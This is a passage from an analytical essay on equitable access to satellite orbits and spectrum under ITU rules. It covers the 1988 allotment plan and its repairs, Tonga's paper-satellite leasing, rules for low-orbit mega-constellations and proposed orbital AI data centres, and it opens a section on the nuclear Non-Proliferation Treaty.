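|---|---|---|
| States that had converted their own allotment | 4 | 10 |
| Networks on the list, including conversions | 45 | 126 |
| Allotments with reduced protection because the holder did not reply | 7 | 23 |

Most of the networks on the list were additional systems or older ones that the plan had accommodated. France, Russia and the two satellite organisations that file through them, Eutelsat and Intersputnik, had 47 of the 126 networks in the upper bands. Some latecomers did well in the lower bands, where China had nine and India seven. Brazil had two there and three in the upper bands. None of these three countries got its networks by converting its national allotment. Indonesia, which had campaigned for the plan alongside India and Brazil, had no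 network on the list.

The list has one entry for sub-Saharan Africa, Côte d'Ivoire, which files on behalf of RASCOM, a regional satellite organisation. This fits Levy's advice that most poor countries would gain more from shared satellites than from separate national rights, though a single case is weak evidence.

Money is the obvious reason so few states used their places. A communications satellite with its launch and insurance usually costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a government can rent capacity on someone else's for far less. The plan's uniform shares made the problem worse. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same 800 MHz as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Tuvalu's place is among the least disturbed in the plan, but a satellite for Tuvalu alone would make no sense.

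The technical assumptions are also out of date. Planners assumed ground dishes 5.5 m across in the lower bands and 2.7 m across in the upper ones. The small terminals that businesses and schools now use need either more power from the satellite or more distance from neighbouring satellites, so a government that wants to serve them has to go outside its envelope and ask for consent.

### The repairs of 2007, 2019 and 2023

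Conferences have revised the 1988 plan several times. In 2007 delegates updated the technical standards and rewrote the procedures, and the changes took effect that November. The dish sizes above come from that update. The ITU now describes some of the 2007 parameters as obsolete.

The 2019 conference made it easier to add new networks. Previously a network counted as affected if the ITU calculated that a newcomer would reduce its ratio of signal to interference by more than a set amount. Since 2019 the newcomer's signal must in most cases also exceed a strength limit, which removes many needless negotiations. The conference also created a special procedure, Resolution 170, for countries that want to serve their own territory but need more than their envelope allows. ITU's *WRC 19 decisions concerning AP30B* restricts it to countries with no network of their own on the list or in the process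 of being added, and each can use it only once. By March 2025 no country had applied, so the consent process was probably not the main reason these countries were absent from the geostationary orbit.

Repairs to the broadcasting plan were more successful. The 2019 conference allowed countries with badly damaged entries to look for better ones. Of the 55 eligible countries, 45 applied, and the next conference, in 2023, accepted 41 new entries (ITU, 2024). Forty replaced damaged entries, and one went to South Sudan, which had never had an entry. Uganda moved from 17 degrees east to 26.6 degrees west, and its worst margin improved from about minus 22 decibels to about minus 5. The drawback is that its new satellite position is lower in the sky, about 23 degrees above the horizon instead of 72.

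The 2023 conference also dealt with the cause of the damage by requiring, in both plans, a country's explicit agreement before anyone reduces its protection by more than a small tolerance. Countries with damaged places in the 1988 plan can apply to have them restored, and by March 2025 two had done so. In the upper bands, the plan's standard is a signal about 125 times as strong as the interference. In May 2023, the interference at Malawi's worst point was eight times as strong as the signal, because Malawi had not replied to proposals that affected it. Most other allotments were still close to the standard or above it.

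### Idle places and guaranteed ones

Copiz argues that efficiency should prevail where the treaty principles of efficient use and equitable access conflict, and that first come, first served with stronger enforcement is the better system. Copiz's concern is that a country can reserve a place it has no means of using, and the place then goes to waste. Cahill similarly worries that a state can obtain a place without showing that it needs one or is able to use it.

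They were right about idleness, since about 165 of 175 states had not converted an allotment. Waste is harder to find. Other countries put 171 entries on the list in the same bands as the idle reserved places, though this counts the two sets of bands separately and some entries belong to the same satellites. Delegates had also chosen bands that few operators were using. For established operators, the reserves probably meant mostly extra time and redesign, and nobody seems to have calculated the total. Copiz's main example of abuse is Tonga's attempt to register sixteen positions, which it made under first come, first served.

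Supporters of reserved places had a good answer to the charge of waste. According to Cahill, developing countries argued that a country's ability to use a position should affect only when it uses it. A state could have a guarantee now and let others use the position until it was ready. The 1988 plan allowed this interim use but did not provide for the holder to be paid or for the interim user to leave. A government can still launch into its allotment, but it has to tolerate whatever interference it has accepted, and until 2023 it could accept interference without knowing it.

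The best evidence that the reserved places were valuable is how hard they were to get for states that joined the ITU after 1988, which had no allotment. Seven of these states applied after the 2019 conference, and every proposal either disturbed existing entries or was disturbed by them. They needed special treatment from the ITU's Radio Regulations Board and then a decision of the 2023 conference, which gave places to nine newer members, including Croatia, Georgia and South Sudan. Seven others, among them Eritrea, Tajikistan and Timor-Leste, still had no place in March 2025, nor did Palestine. Reserving places for everyone therefore created new latecomers, who had a much harder time getting places than countries that were already members in 1988.

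By 2024, 116 of the ITU's 193 members had filed for at least one satellite network outside the plans, many more than ever converted an allotment. First come, first served therefore does not shut most countries out of filing. But this is little evidence that latecomers did better without reserves, because filing is cheap, the figure includes small research satellites in low orbits, and a filing does not mean that a country ends up with a working communications satellite.

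The argument has now moved to higher frequencies, and the next world radio conference, in 2027, will consider access to bands between 37.5 and 51.4 GHz. UCC's *Brief of AI 1.6* (2026), a paper by Uganda's communications regulator on the conference's agenda item 1.6, describes one option with special measures for equitable access, which would draw on the two older plans and on Resolution 170.

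## Paper satellites and Tonga's orbital slots

Outside the bands with reserved positions, a country without a satellite could get a position in geostationary orbit by filing first. Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, did this around 1990 and rented its positions to foreign companies. During the 1990s many governments filed with the ITU for satellites that nobody was going to build, known as paper satellites, and real projects had to wait in the same queue.

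### Sixteen filings

The idea came from Mats Nilson, an American who had been chief strategic planner at Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite operator. Nilson had noticed that Intelsat was not claiming positions over Asia and the Pacific. In the early 1980s he got an American licence for two positions, but the US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), withdrew it in 1985 because his company had not secured the money to use it. The ITU, by contrast, let any member government file for free without showing that it had funds. The fullest account is van Fossen (1999), *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture*.

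Nilson began lobbying Tonga's king in 1987. In February 1989 a private company, Tongasat, became the kingdom's exclusive satellite agent for fifty years. Nilson and another American owned 20% each, and the king's daughter, Princess Pilolevu, soon owned the other 60%.

Copiz dates Tonga's filings to 1988–1990, while van Fossen says Tonga registered its claims on 23 March 1990. Both count sixteen positions, about 9% of the 180 that fit on the ring at two-degree spacing. Nilson hoped to rent each for about $2 million a year.

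Five Intelsat members protested to the ITU's registration board that Tonga meant to hoard positions and lease them for profit. In August 1990 Intelsat itself asked the ITU to change the rules, and it accused Tongasat of "financial speculation in the geo-stationary orbit". Intelsat was also defending its own business, since Tongasat's customers could undercut its prices. Columbia Communications, an American competitor, later asked the FCC to bar American ground stations from using satellites in Tonga's positions. (Some later accounts attribute this complaint to the country Colombia, apparently because the names are so similar.)

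In June 1991 Tonga settled with the board, giving up ten positions and keeping six, with rights until 1999. It soon added three more, for a total of nine. By van Fossen's count, only the United States, Britain, the former Soviet Union, China and Japan had larger approved claims.

### The leases

Copiz reports that Tongasat leased one position to Unicom, a Colorado company, and auctioned the other five for $2 million a year each. Van Fossen, who worked from trade magazines and Tongan newspapers, describes a smaller business. Unicom leased two positions in 1991 and never put a satellite in either. Rimsat, an Indiana company founded to fill Tonga's positions with cheap Russian satellites, leased two for ten years. It agreed to pay $1.2 million up front, $1.5 million for each satellite and $100,000 a month. That comes to about $0.8 million a year for each position if the $1.5 million was a single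 payment, and is close to Copiz's $2 million only if it was due every year.

Rimsat had three satellites in Tonga's positions by May 1994. A transponder, the unit on a satellite that receives a signal and sends it back down, cost as little as $700,000 a year there, less than half the normal price. Rimsat's customers included two television companies in Madras, so some of the benefit went to broadcasters in India, a much larger developing country. But Rimsat lost $10 million in 1994 and went bankrupt, owing Tongasat $2.5 million. Its Russian suppliers took over the two remaining satellites in 1995. By early 1998, only two of Tonga's nine positions held satellites whose operators paid fees.

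### Indonesia and China move in

In July 1992 a private Indonesian company moved an eight-year-old satellite, Palapa B1, to 134 degrees east, one of Tonga's approved positions. The Indonesians pointed out that Tonga was not using the position and argued that two satellites could share it. Tonga threatened to put a satellite into an Indonesian position and jam Indonesia's telecommunications links.

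After a meeting at the ITU in October 1993, the two governments agreed to share the position for the remaining life of Palapa B1, which they expected to be about six months. Tonga later maintained that the sharing ended in October 1995, while Indonesia said it had no end date. In 1996 Tonga accused Indonesia of jamming the position from Sumatra, which Indonesia denied. Talks in Sydney collapsed in February 1997. The dispute ended for a time when both sides adjusted their satellites so that both could operate there.

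Tonga fared better in its dispute with China. In July 1994 the Chinese satellite Apstar 1 went into orbit at 131 degrees east, one degree from a Tongan position in use and one degree from a Japanese satellite. After Tonga and Japan protested, its owners moved it to 138 degrees east, an empty Tongan position, and began paying Tonga fees. In both disputes, registration gave Tonga grounds to complain but no power to remove the other country's satellite.

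### Who received the money

Under its first agreement with Tongasat, the Tongan government was due half of the net profits, and from June 1994 half of the gross. Tongasat paid $636,494 for 1994 and $492,106 for 1995 into the Tonga Trust Fund, which held most of its money abroad. The 1994 payment equalled about 1.6% of the government's yearly revenue, compared with the 25% Nilson had predicted. Little of the fund reached the budget. In 1993–94 the finance ministry expected T$11.4 million from it and received T$45,708.

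Much larger sums came from China. In 2006 Tongasat discovered a Chinese satellite at Tonga's position at 130 degrees east. RNZ (2018), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reports that China paid Tonga $49.9 million in two instalments, and that 93% went to Tongasat, by then owned 80% by the princess and 20% by Nilson. That is about $46.4 million, consistent with the "over USD$46 million" in Matangi Tonga's *Tongasat not entitled to receive multi-million Chinese grant-aid for Tonga, court decides* (2018). According to RNZ (2019), the government of the day had expected an even split. That would have left the state about $25 million instead of $3.5 million.

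Tonga's Public Service Association and the politician 'Akilisi Pōhiva sued, and in *Public Service Association Incorporation v Kingdom of Tonga* (2018), Lord Chief Justice Paulsen of the Supreme Court ruled that the payments to Tongasat were unlawful. He wrote that there was "simply no room to argue" that the money was anything other than grant aid, as quoted by Kaniva Tonga (2018). Although Pōhiva had become prime minister, the state had still made no claim to recover the money, Matangi Tonga noted. Tongasat appealed, but in August 2019 the court put the appeal on hold until the company paid security for legal costs, according to RNZ's *Tonga's Supreme Court stays Tongasat appeal until costs paid* (2019).

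### Why paper satellites paid

In the unplanned bands, a government first sent the ITU an advance notice, which gave it no rights. At least six months later, it could request coordination, the negotiation with governments whose networks its own might disturb. Once it made the request, later applicants had to take its network into account. The government had six years from the advance notice to put a satellite into service, or nine with an extension.

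The ITU's *Report of the Special Committee to the Director of the Radiocommunication Bureau* (1997) explains why governments overfiled. A filing cost little to prepare, the government faced no penalty if the satellite never flew, and the right it gained could be worth a great deal. The committee wrote that the system offered paper satellites "all benefits and virtually no costs or risks".

Speculation was only one motive. Some governments filed to keep rivals out, and some claimed more power or wider coverage than they needed in case their plans grew. Others expected hard negotiations and filed for several positions, hoping to get one. This last practice makes the problem worse, because the more paper networks there are in the queue, the more positions an honest applicant has to request.

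The committee blamed governments in general for overfiling, but large companies also took part. GE Americom, which controlled more positions over the United States than any other company, asked the government of Gibraltar for rights to twelve international positions, three more than Tonga held. Mauritius and Singapore also filed for many positions, apparently to offer them to foreign companies.

Oberst (2001) reported in *More On Paper Satellites* that the ITU was receiving about 42 coordination requests a month in mid-2000. Tonga's sixteen filings equalled eleven or twelve days of requests at that rate, so Tonga can't have caused much of the queue. Operators launched only about 75 satellites a year. Almost every position on the geostationary ring had several filings, and some had a dozen. Oberst, a satellite lawyer, estimated that close to 400 of the 448 satellites listed for service around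 2004 existed only on paper.

### Disclosure, fees and deadlines

The 1997 world radio conference adopted Resolution 49, which requires a government to name the satellite's manufacturer, operator and launch company, and to give the delivery and launch dates in the contracts (ITU, 1998). If the government misses the deadline, its network loses its place and other applicants can ignore the network.

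The early results were modest. *Paper Satellites* (Oberst, 2000) reports that the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau examined 460 networks and planned to cancel about 26, or 6%, while others awaited a decision by the next conference. A government could also hold a place for years before it had to disclose a manufacturer.

Delegates in 1997 also discussed stronger financial measures, including a deposit that a government would get back when its satellite launched. A speculator would have lost the whole deposit, while a serious operator would have lost little beyond the use of the money. The deposit would also have shut out governments that could not raise it, probably including Tonga. Delegates could not agree on it, and several doubted that the conference had the power to introduce it. Some members of the ITU's Radio Regulations Board later raised the idea of auctioning orbital positions, but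 US law instructs the FCC to oppose any ITU move to do so.

ITU members did agree to charge for processing, starting in 1999. The ITU's *Scrambling for Space in Space* (2002) reports that some developing countries objected that fees conflict with equitable access. There was also a dispute over a conference decision to cancel any filing whose fee went unpaid for six months. By 2017 the fees ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of euros. If a slot would rent for $0.8 million a year for ten years, a fee of 50,000 is worth paying when the chance of finding a tenant is better than about one in 160. Fees of that size discourage careless filing but don't deter serious speculators.

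In 2002 Colombia proposed rules that would favour latecomers directly, including priority for countries with no registered satellite network. According to Oberst's *Equitable Access To Space*, other governments replied that operators could not finance a satellite if a later applicant might jump ahead of them. Oberst thought most of the proposals had no chance.

The 1997 conference also shortened the time allowed for bringing a network into use, and the limit is now seven years. How well this use-it-or-lose-it rule works depends on what counts as use. Via Satellite's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (January 2003) reported that Tongasat had bought an old satellite, renamed it Esiafi-1 and moved it to 70 degrees east. The company promised telephone and data services, but sceptics could suspect that the satellite was there only to keep the ITU from taking the position away.

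Until 2012 the rules did not define bringing a network into use. Since then a satellite able to use the registered frequencies has had to stay at the position for 90 days in a row. *“Paper Satellites” and the Free Use of Outer Space* (Galeriu 2018) describes how hard it was to enforce the deadline before that. Iran had registered networks at 34 and 26 degrees east, and the Radio Regulations Board doubted that either satellite existed, but it would not contradict a government's word that a network was in use. The board removed the first network, citing a suspension of service of more than two years. It let Iran keep the second, which then had to share frequencies with French and Saudi networks.

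Cancellation worked better from 2009, when the ITU asked governments to remove unused entries and began investigating. By Galeriu's account, this led to the removal of 145 networks, 45% of those investigated. That share may not hold for the whole register, because the ITU presumably began with suspicious cases. Still, Resolution 49 had been in force for more than a decade without removing these networks.

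### How far the backlog fell

Disclosure and the first fees did not shorten the queue for coordination. It grew until the start of 2002 and then fell by more than a third within a year:

| Date | Requests waiting | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| December 1999 | 1,352 | 90 weeks |
| January 2002 | 1,426 | 154 weeks |
| December 2002 | 890 | 129 weeks |

The ITU's *SATBAG report to WRC-03* (2003), the source of the 2002 figures, also records a drop in new requests from over 40 a month to 17.5. At that rate about 210 requests arrived in 2002, so the ITU must have cleared nearly 750 for the queue to shrink by 536. If requests had kept arriving at 40 a month, the queue would have shrunk by only about 270. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from fewer requests and half from faster processing, which the report attributes to automation, new procedures and extra money for staff.

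It is harder to say why governments filed less. The fall coincided with the fees and an economic downturn, and the report names both without separating their effects. It warns that some of the causes could be temporary and that nobody had solved the underlying problem. Not all the requests in the queue were for paper satellites. At one point 60% were modifications of earlier requests, and governments had to submit some of these modifications because the rules had changed.

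### Income for Tonga, or for its agents

In Tonga's defence, it had no satellites, no launchers and little money, and the rules let it turn an international right into income. It would probably have earned nothing by waiting until it could build a satellite. The governments that objected had obtained their own positions under the same rule. By van Fossen's count, American-owned satellites held almost half of the positions in use.

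Recorded payments to the Tongan government total roughly $7 million over two decades, including a $600,000 "gift" in 1993 and a cheque for about $1.9 million in 1998. The list is probably incomplete, but Tongasat received more than six times that total from the Chinese settlement alone. Nilson also owned 11.25% of Rimsat while holding his 20% of Tongasat, so he had an interest on both sides of the lease. The princess replaced him as managing director in 1994, citing this conflict.

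Ordinary Tongans got little service from the orbital slots. The satellite launched in May 1994 had one transponder set aside for Tonga, but by 1998 neither of the country's telephone companies had any link with Tongasat. When Tonga Telecom wanted to connect five islands in 1996, it ordered ground stations built to the standard of Intelsat, Tongasat's main opponent.

The Tongan public got a poor return mostly because an arrangement inside the country gave exclusive rights and half the revenue to a company owned by the king's daughter and foreign partners. A government that leased its positions directly and published the accounts could have kept far more. The ITU's rules did nothing to encourage this, because the ITU does not control how a government uses a position or who collects the rent.

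Galeriu objects that leasing to the highest bidder favours wealthy states and raises prices for everyone else. Prices in Tonga's positions fell, however, at least while Rimsat's cheap satellites lasted. Leasing continued after the dispute. Morozova (2015), a lawyer at the satellite organisation Intersputnik, describes a "secondary market" in leased positions, although the right to a position is temporary and its holder cannot sell it. In October 2023 Tonga gained a customer for a different kind of orbit when the American company SpaceX filed through it for a planned network of 29,988 satellites (de Selding 2023, *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network*).

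## Satellite constellations in low orbit

SpaceX's filing through Tonga was for low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. Governments have filed for far more satellites there than the geostationary ring could hold. *SNIFFLES I* (2026), a study of the radio noise that satellites make, puts the total at about 1.8 million by November 2025, a figure obtained informally from the ITU's filing branch. Around 11,800 working satellites were in orbit at about that time, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Radio Frequency Spectrum for Satellite Use*. That is roughly 150 satellites on file for each one in orbit. No country has a reserved share of low orbit. Earlier filers have priority, and since 2019 they have had to meet staged deadlines to keep it.

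### How moving satellites share frequencies

A satellite 550 km up, a common height for broadband, circles the Earth in about 96 minutes. It stays above a given town's horizon for little more than ten minutes at a time and has only about 4% of the Earth's surface in view, against 42% for a geostationary satellite. Continuous service therefore requires a constellation, a large group of satellites that pass users from one to the next. But a signal takes only about 4 milliseconds to go up and down, compared with 240 for a geostationary satellite.

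A constellation's operator claims a set of frequencies for a described group of orbits, whereas a geostationary operator claims a fixed point on the ring. The constellation's satellites pass over many countries, so those launched to serve only Rwanda would also fly over Brazil and Indonesia. Two constellations can use the same frequencies except when a satellite from each is in the same part of the sky, because a dish pointed at one then picks up both. To avoid this, an operator can switch to another satellite, change frequency or agree with its rival to split the band.

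An operator that files later has to reach an agreement with those that filed earlier, which is harder for a small network. In a constellation of 8,000 evenly spread satellites, about 320 are above any user's horizon, so the operator can usually switch to another one. A newcomer with two satellites in view often cannot, and its users lose speed or service.

A place in the ITU's register does not mean that these conflicts have been settled. Viasat's *Market Access for Satellite Services in the New Space Age* (2026) points out that the ITU does not test whether one constellation can share frequencies with another, and that a constellation can enter the register before its operator has finished negotiating. The ITU limits the interference that constellations may cause to geostationary satellites, which helps protect the reserved places of 1988. Viasat complains that some operators split one constellation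 into several filings, each of which meets the limits although the whole constellation would exceed them. Viasat sells geostationary services that compete with constellations, but the head of the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau has also warned that splitting may weaken the limits.

Satellites in low orbit also need physical room, which the ITU does not allocate. Viasat describes one constellation, evidently SpaceX's Starlink, that is planned to have 49,000 satellites at altitudes between 240 and 684 km. Later operators have to steer around it. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* reports that Starlink satellites made 145,000 manoeuvres to avoid collisions in the six months before July 2025.

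### The deadlines of 2019

A government has seven years from its filing to get a first satellite into orbit. Under the older rules, that one satellite could secure a place for a constellation of thousands. In 2019 the world radio conference adopted Resolution 35, a use-it-or-lose-it rule with staged deadlines. According to ITU's *Non-geostationary satellite systems*, the operator must have 10% of the constellation in orbit two years after the seven-year period ends, 50% after five years, and all of it, or all but one satellite, after seven.

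If an operator misses the 10% deadline, the government must cut its filing to no more than ten times the number of satellites in orbit. For a missed 50% deadline the limit is twice the number in orbit, and for a missed final deadline it is the number in orbit. The satellites left in the filing keep their original priority.

The rule applies only to certain services and frequency bands, mainly those that broadband constellations use. It is rather generous to operators that can launch quickly, since each satellite in orbit at the first deadline protects the operator's claim to nine that do not exist yet. A latecomer that files for 100 satellites needs ten of them in orbit nine years after filing, which a middle-income country could probably manage. The deadlines are therefore not much of an obstacle to modest national systems, which have more difficulty working around everyone who filed before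 them.

China could miss the deadlines. Brown Political Review's *First Come, Only Served* argues that China's two planned constellations, Guowang and Qianfan, had almost no chance of launching 10% of their 28,000 satellites by 2026. But a 10% deadline in 2026 implies a 2017 filing, and any satellites China filed for after that have later deadlines.

### Rwanda's filing for 327,320 satellites

On 21 September 2021 the ITU received a filing from Rwanda for a satellite network called Cinnamon-937. Fourmilab's *Rwanda Files to Operate 327,320 Satellite Constellation* (2021) quotes the filing's notes, which describe 27 orbital shells, or sets of orbits with the same tilt. The notes list 12,960 satellites in each of 26 shells. Those shells alone would hold 336,960 satellites, more than the total in the title, so either the total or the shell size is wrong by about 3%.

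If the seven years began that day and Rwanda's frequencies are among those the rule covers, the deadlines are as follows. The last column applies if the operator launches 3,000 satellites by 2028 and then stops.

| Deadline | Required in orbit | Filing after the deadline, with 3,000 in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September 2028 | 1 | 327,320 |
| 21 September 2030 | 32,732 | 30,000 |
| 21 September 2033 | 163,660 | 6,000 |
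| 21 September 2035 | 327,320 | 3,000 |

If no satellite is in orbit by September 2028, the filing lapses. The 2030 requirement is nearly three times the number of satellites working worldwide in 2025. To meet the final requirement, the operator would have to launch about 224 satellites a day for two years. Even at $500,000 per satellite, including launch, the constellation would cost $164 billion, more than ten times Rwanda's annual GDP.

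Nobody is likely to build all 327,320 satellites, but a single one would keep the full filing valid until September 2030. For the nine years up to that date, later applicants on the same frequencies formally have to take the full number into account, although Resolution 35 eventually removes constellations that exist only on paper.

Francis Ngabo, the head of Rwanda's space agency, told The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, that the filing would help make Rwanda a hub for the African space industry and secure the option of launching satellites later. The heads of the African Union's and South Africa's space agencies said the filing surprised them, according to Space Intel Report. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who tracks satellites, guessed that Rwanda wanted to establish that Americans would not own all of low orbit.

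Advanced Television's *Wyler now involved with 400,000+ satellites* (2023) reports that E-Space, a start-up led by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler, had filed for more than 300,000 satellites through Rwanda and had three demonstration satellites in orbit. E-Space later registered another 116,640 through France. De Selding's *E-Space registers 116,640-satellite C-band network with ITU through France* described the Rwandan network as scaled back, though the company said it remained committed to the filing.

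In Rwanda's arrangement with E-Space, much as in Tonga's with its foreign partners, a latecomer supplies the right to file and an outside company supplies the plan. Each government gets one filing a year without a processing fee. At a meeting of the ITU Council in 2026, one member said that developing countries often used these free filings to help developed countries, and wanted to restrict them to purposes such as regional satellite projects. Other members defended the free filings as important for equitable access.

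### Brazil's objection

Brazil wants the ITU to abandon its first-come, first-served rule for global constellations. Carlos Baigorri, president of the Brazilian telecommunications regulator Anatel, made the case in Washington in December 2025, as Alta Grove's *The president of Brazil's Anatel telecom regulator on changing ITU rules* reports. Article 44 of the ITU's constitution gives all countries a legal right of access to orbit, but they become able to use it at different times. If the countries that are ready now fill low orbit, the right will be worthless to the others by the time they are ready. Baigorri called the rule unfair because it gives a common asset to "whoever gets there first".

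This repeats the argument of 1979, which is stronger in low orbit in one respect. A single company can file for tens of thousands of satellites at the most useful altitudes, and better antennas, which made room for more satellites in geostationary orbit, do not prevent collisions.

It is weaker in another respect, because nobody has shown how full low orbit is. De Selding reports in *Brazil, Saudi Arabia want ITU to reserve LEO capacity for developing nations* that the two countries set out to estimate, in a joint study under the ITU, how many satellites low orbit can carry and when governments should step in to protect access. Any estimate will depend on how close together operators may fly, how much interference users must accept and how reliably operators remove dead satellites, so a government that wants early intervention can choose cautious assumptions and an operator can choose optimistic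 ones.

Baigorri did not explain how reserved shares would work for satellites that circle the whole Earth. The geostationary plan could give every country the same 800 MHz because the beams covered separate territories from separate positions. If each country instead received frequencies that it alone could use worldwide, its share would be much smaller. Viasat counts about 51 GHz of satellite spectrum below 100 GHz, which would give each of the ITU's 194 members about 260 MHz if split equally. Judging by the geostationary record, most of that would lie idle for decades.

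Another remedy, proposed in *First Come, Only Served*, is for the ITU to grant each member guaranteed frequencies now and let it sell them, so that poor countries would earn money and efficient operators could still expand. But the money may not reach the public, as most of Tonga's did not. The legal scholars Berna Akcali Gur and Joanna Kulesza, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, want international organisations to recognise a right of access to spectrum for developing countries. They would use that right to demand reliable and affordable connections rather than a place in orbit.

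Operators argue mainly that their investment needs protection. A constellation costs billions of dollars before it has a customer, and lenders want to know that a later applicant cannot push it aside. Governments made the same argument when Colombia proposed priority for newcomers in 2002. Operators can also argue that they already serve the countries in question. The ITU lists rural broadband, schools and health care among the uses of low-orbit networks. A country can have these as soon as it licenses a foreign system, whereas a reserved share gives it nothing until somebody pays for satellites. SpaceX and Amazon have gone further and asked regulators to loosen the limits on interference with geostationary satellites, calling those limits outdated.

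I find the service argument convincing for a country that needs connections soon, and much less so for one that wants control over them.

Viasat quotes one operator as boasting that "there will be two players in LEO" (low Earth orbit). A country that depends on two foreign companies has little say over price or continued supply.

A government controls who may serve customers on its own territory. Viasat expects no international agreement soon, so it advises countries to attach conditions to the licences they grant to constellations. At an ITU development conference in 2025, 52 countries asked for guidelines on judging such services, advance notice to affected governments, and measures against dominance in orbit. But licensing also has limits, because the ITU cannot force an operator to stop an unauthorised service. Alta Grove notes that Starlink terminals work in Iran against the government's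 wishes.

Brazil has been slow to use its licensing power. Queiroz (2026), in *Starlink avança enquanto Anatel adia regras de concorrência*, reports that Anatel still had not finished its rules on the concentration of orbital resources in November 2026, when Starlink applied for another 17.85 GHz of spectrum. Earlier that year, Starlink had asked for frequencies to connect directly to mobile phones. TeleSemana's *¿Cancha inclinada a favor del D2D en Brasil?* (2026) reports that Brazilian mobile companies objected that they have to bid for spectrum at auction, while Starlink would get it through an administrative procedure.

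### Resolution 74 and the Doha conference

The ITU's members have so far responded to the equity claim with studies. In 2022 the plenipotentiary conference, the ITU's highest body, called for urgent work on the growing use of low orbits and on equitable access to them. According to ESPI (2024), a European space policy institute, this led to Resolution 74, which the Radiocommunication Assembly adopted in November 2023.

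The resolution, ITU (2023), repeats the promise of equitable access and the special needs of developing countries. It calls for continued technical work on interference, a handbook of best practices, and guidance on end-of-life satellite disposal. It does not reserve shares, limit the size of constellations or change priority. Safer disposal would help latecomers by leaving them a cleaner orbit, but it would not give them a place in it.

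A stronger proposal came up at the world radio conference a few weeks later. *Draft New Resolution*, a Chinese text of 5 December 2023 among the papers of the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), would have had the next conference develop rules for "fair, equitable access" to low and medium orbits. APT's revised draft two days later aimed instead for "rational and compatible use" and covered only one kind of satellite service, presumably because other delegations had objected. According to Transfinite's *WRC 2027 Agenda Item Details*, the conference recorded in its minutes an invitation to take part in the work on Resolution 74, and fair use of low orbits did not become a separate agenda item.

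Developing countries have most of the votes at the ITU, as they did in 1979, but its conferences usually seek consensus, and a government can opt out of rules it dislikes. According to ITU officials cited by Alta Grove, the United States, China and Russia do not want the organisation to take responsibility for the sustainability of orbits. China and Russia did join a BRICS declaration in June 2025 that the rules for low orbits "can be improved", but this commits them to very little.

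The plenipotentiary conference met again in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists its announced decisions, which cover artificial intelligence, the resilience of cables and satellite systems, affordable connections and several other subjects. None of them changes access to low orbit. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 states attended and 158 signed the final texts. The ITU has opened these texts only to authorised users, so they may include smaller provisions on access to low orbit.

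The main decision on space concerned the Moon. *ITU sets sights on the Moon* (Gibson, 2026) describes a resolution that calls for new ways to provide radio links for lunar missions. China, Russia and Brazil submitted it together (Global Times, *ITU adopts first-ever resolution on spectrum use for lunar exploration*, 2026). Only ten countries have filed for lunar projects so far, so rules made now would come before most of the claims. Brazil says the ITU failed to make rules that early for low orbit.

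The next world radio conference meets in Shanghai from 18 October to 12 November 2027. Its agenda includes equitable access to certain high-frequency satellite bands, the item Uganda's regulator wrote about. It also covers unauthorised ground terminals, direct links from satellites to phones, and interference with radio astronomy. Brazil can raise its wider case there, but the closest agenda item is the one on high-frequency bands. The United States had settled its positions on 20 agenda items by late November 2026, according to SatNews' *United States Finalizes 20 Agenda Item Positions Ahead of WRC-27 Spectrum Negotiations* (2026).

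### AI data centres in orbit

At the end of January 2026, SpaceX asked the FCC to approve a constellation of up to one million satellites that would serve as AI data centres. A few days later, SpaceX announced it was acquiring the AI company xAI. The Space Review reports that another company, Starcloud, trained an AI model in orbit in December 2025, and that Google plans a group of about 80 satellites called Project Suncatcher. Google's own announcement was more modest, with two prototypes due by early 2027. Orbit appeals to these companies because it offers steady sunlight for power and avoids the shortages of grid capacity, water and land that slow construction on the ground.

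Approval from the FCC would cover SpaceX's obligations under American law. The US government also has to file with the ITU to protect the frequencies internationally. If it had filed in January 2026 for all one million satellites, in bands that Resolution 35 covers, SpaceX would need 100,000 in orbit by January 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. If SpaceX had 40,000 in orbit in 2035, about five times the Starlink fleet of 2025, it would keep a claim to 400,000. American regulators were still considering the proposal in late November 2026.

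An opinion piece in The Space Review argues that such plans would shut the Global South out of low orbit, and it calls for a moratorium until governments agree on rules. It rejects the reply that poorer countries could simply buy computing time from the satellites. During the conflict between the United States and Iran, commercial operators stopped selling satellite images of the region under pressure from the US government, and the article argues that governments could cut off orbital compute in the same way.

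That risk also exists with data centres on the ground, but a country that hosts one can tax the operator, inspect the building and set conditions on its electricity supply. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, so a country beneath an orbital data centre has none of these powers. It can only refuse to license the radio links to its own territory.

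The ITU's rules might not restrict these constellations much. They cover radio frequencies up to 3,000 GHz, but satellites can also send data to one another by laser, at frequencies far above that limit. A data-centre constellation that used lasers for most of its traffic, and sent results to the ground through an existing network such as Starlink, would need few radio frequencies of its own. It would still occupy orbits, and the ITU has no procedure for a latecomer to claim a share of those.

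## Nuclear technology and the right to peaceful use

Established users of radio frequencies and orbits defended their priority by citing interference and the money they had invested. Holders of nuclear technology have another reason to refuse latecomers, because some of the equipment that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), on which some proposals for an AI treaty are modelled, contains both the latecomers' right of access and the control meant to prevent catastrophe. Governments have argued about the limits of that right ever since.

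### The bargain of 1968

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) as nuclear-weapon states. Every other country joins as a non-nuclear state. The treaty has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

Under Article II, the non-nuclear states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III, they accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to verify that nuclear technology stays in peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked organisation, carries out the safeguards. Article III also bars members from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards cover the material.

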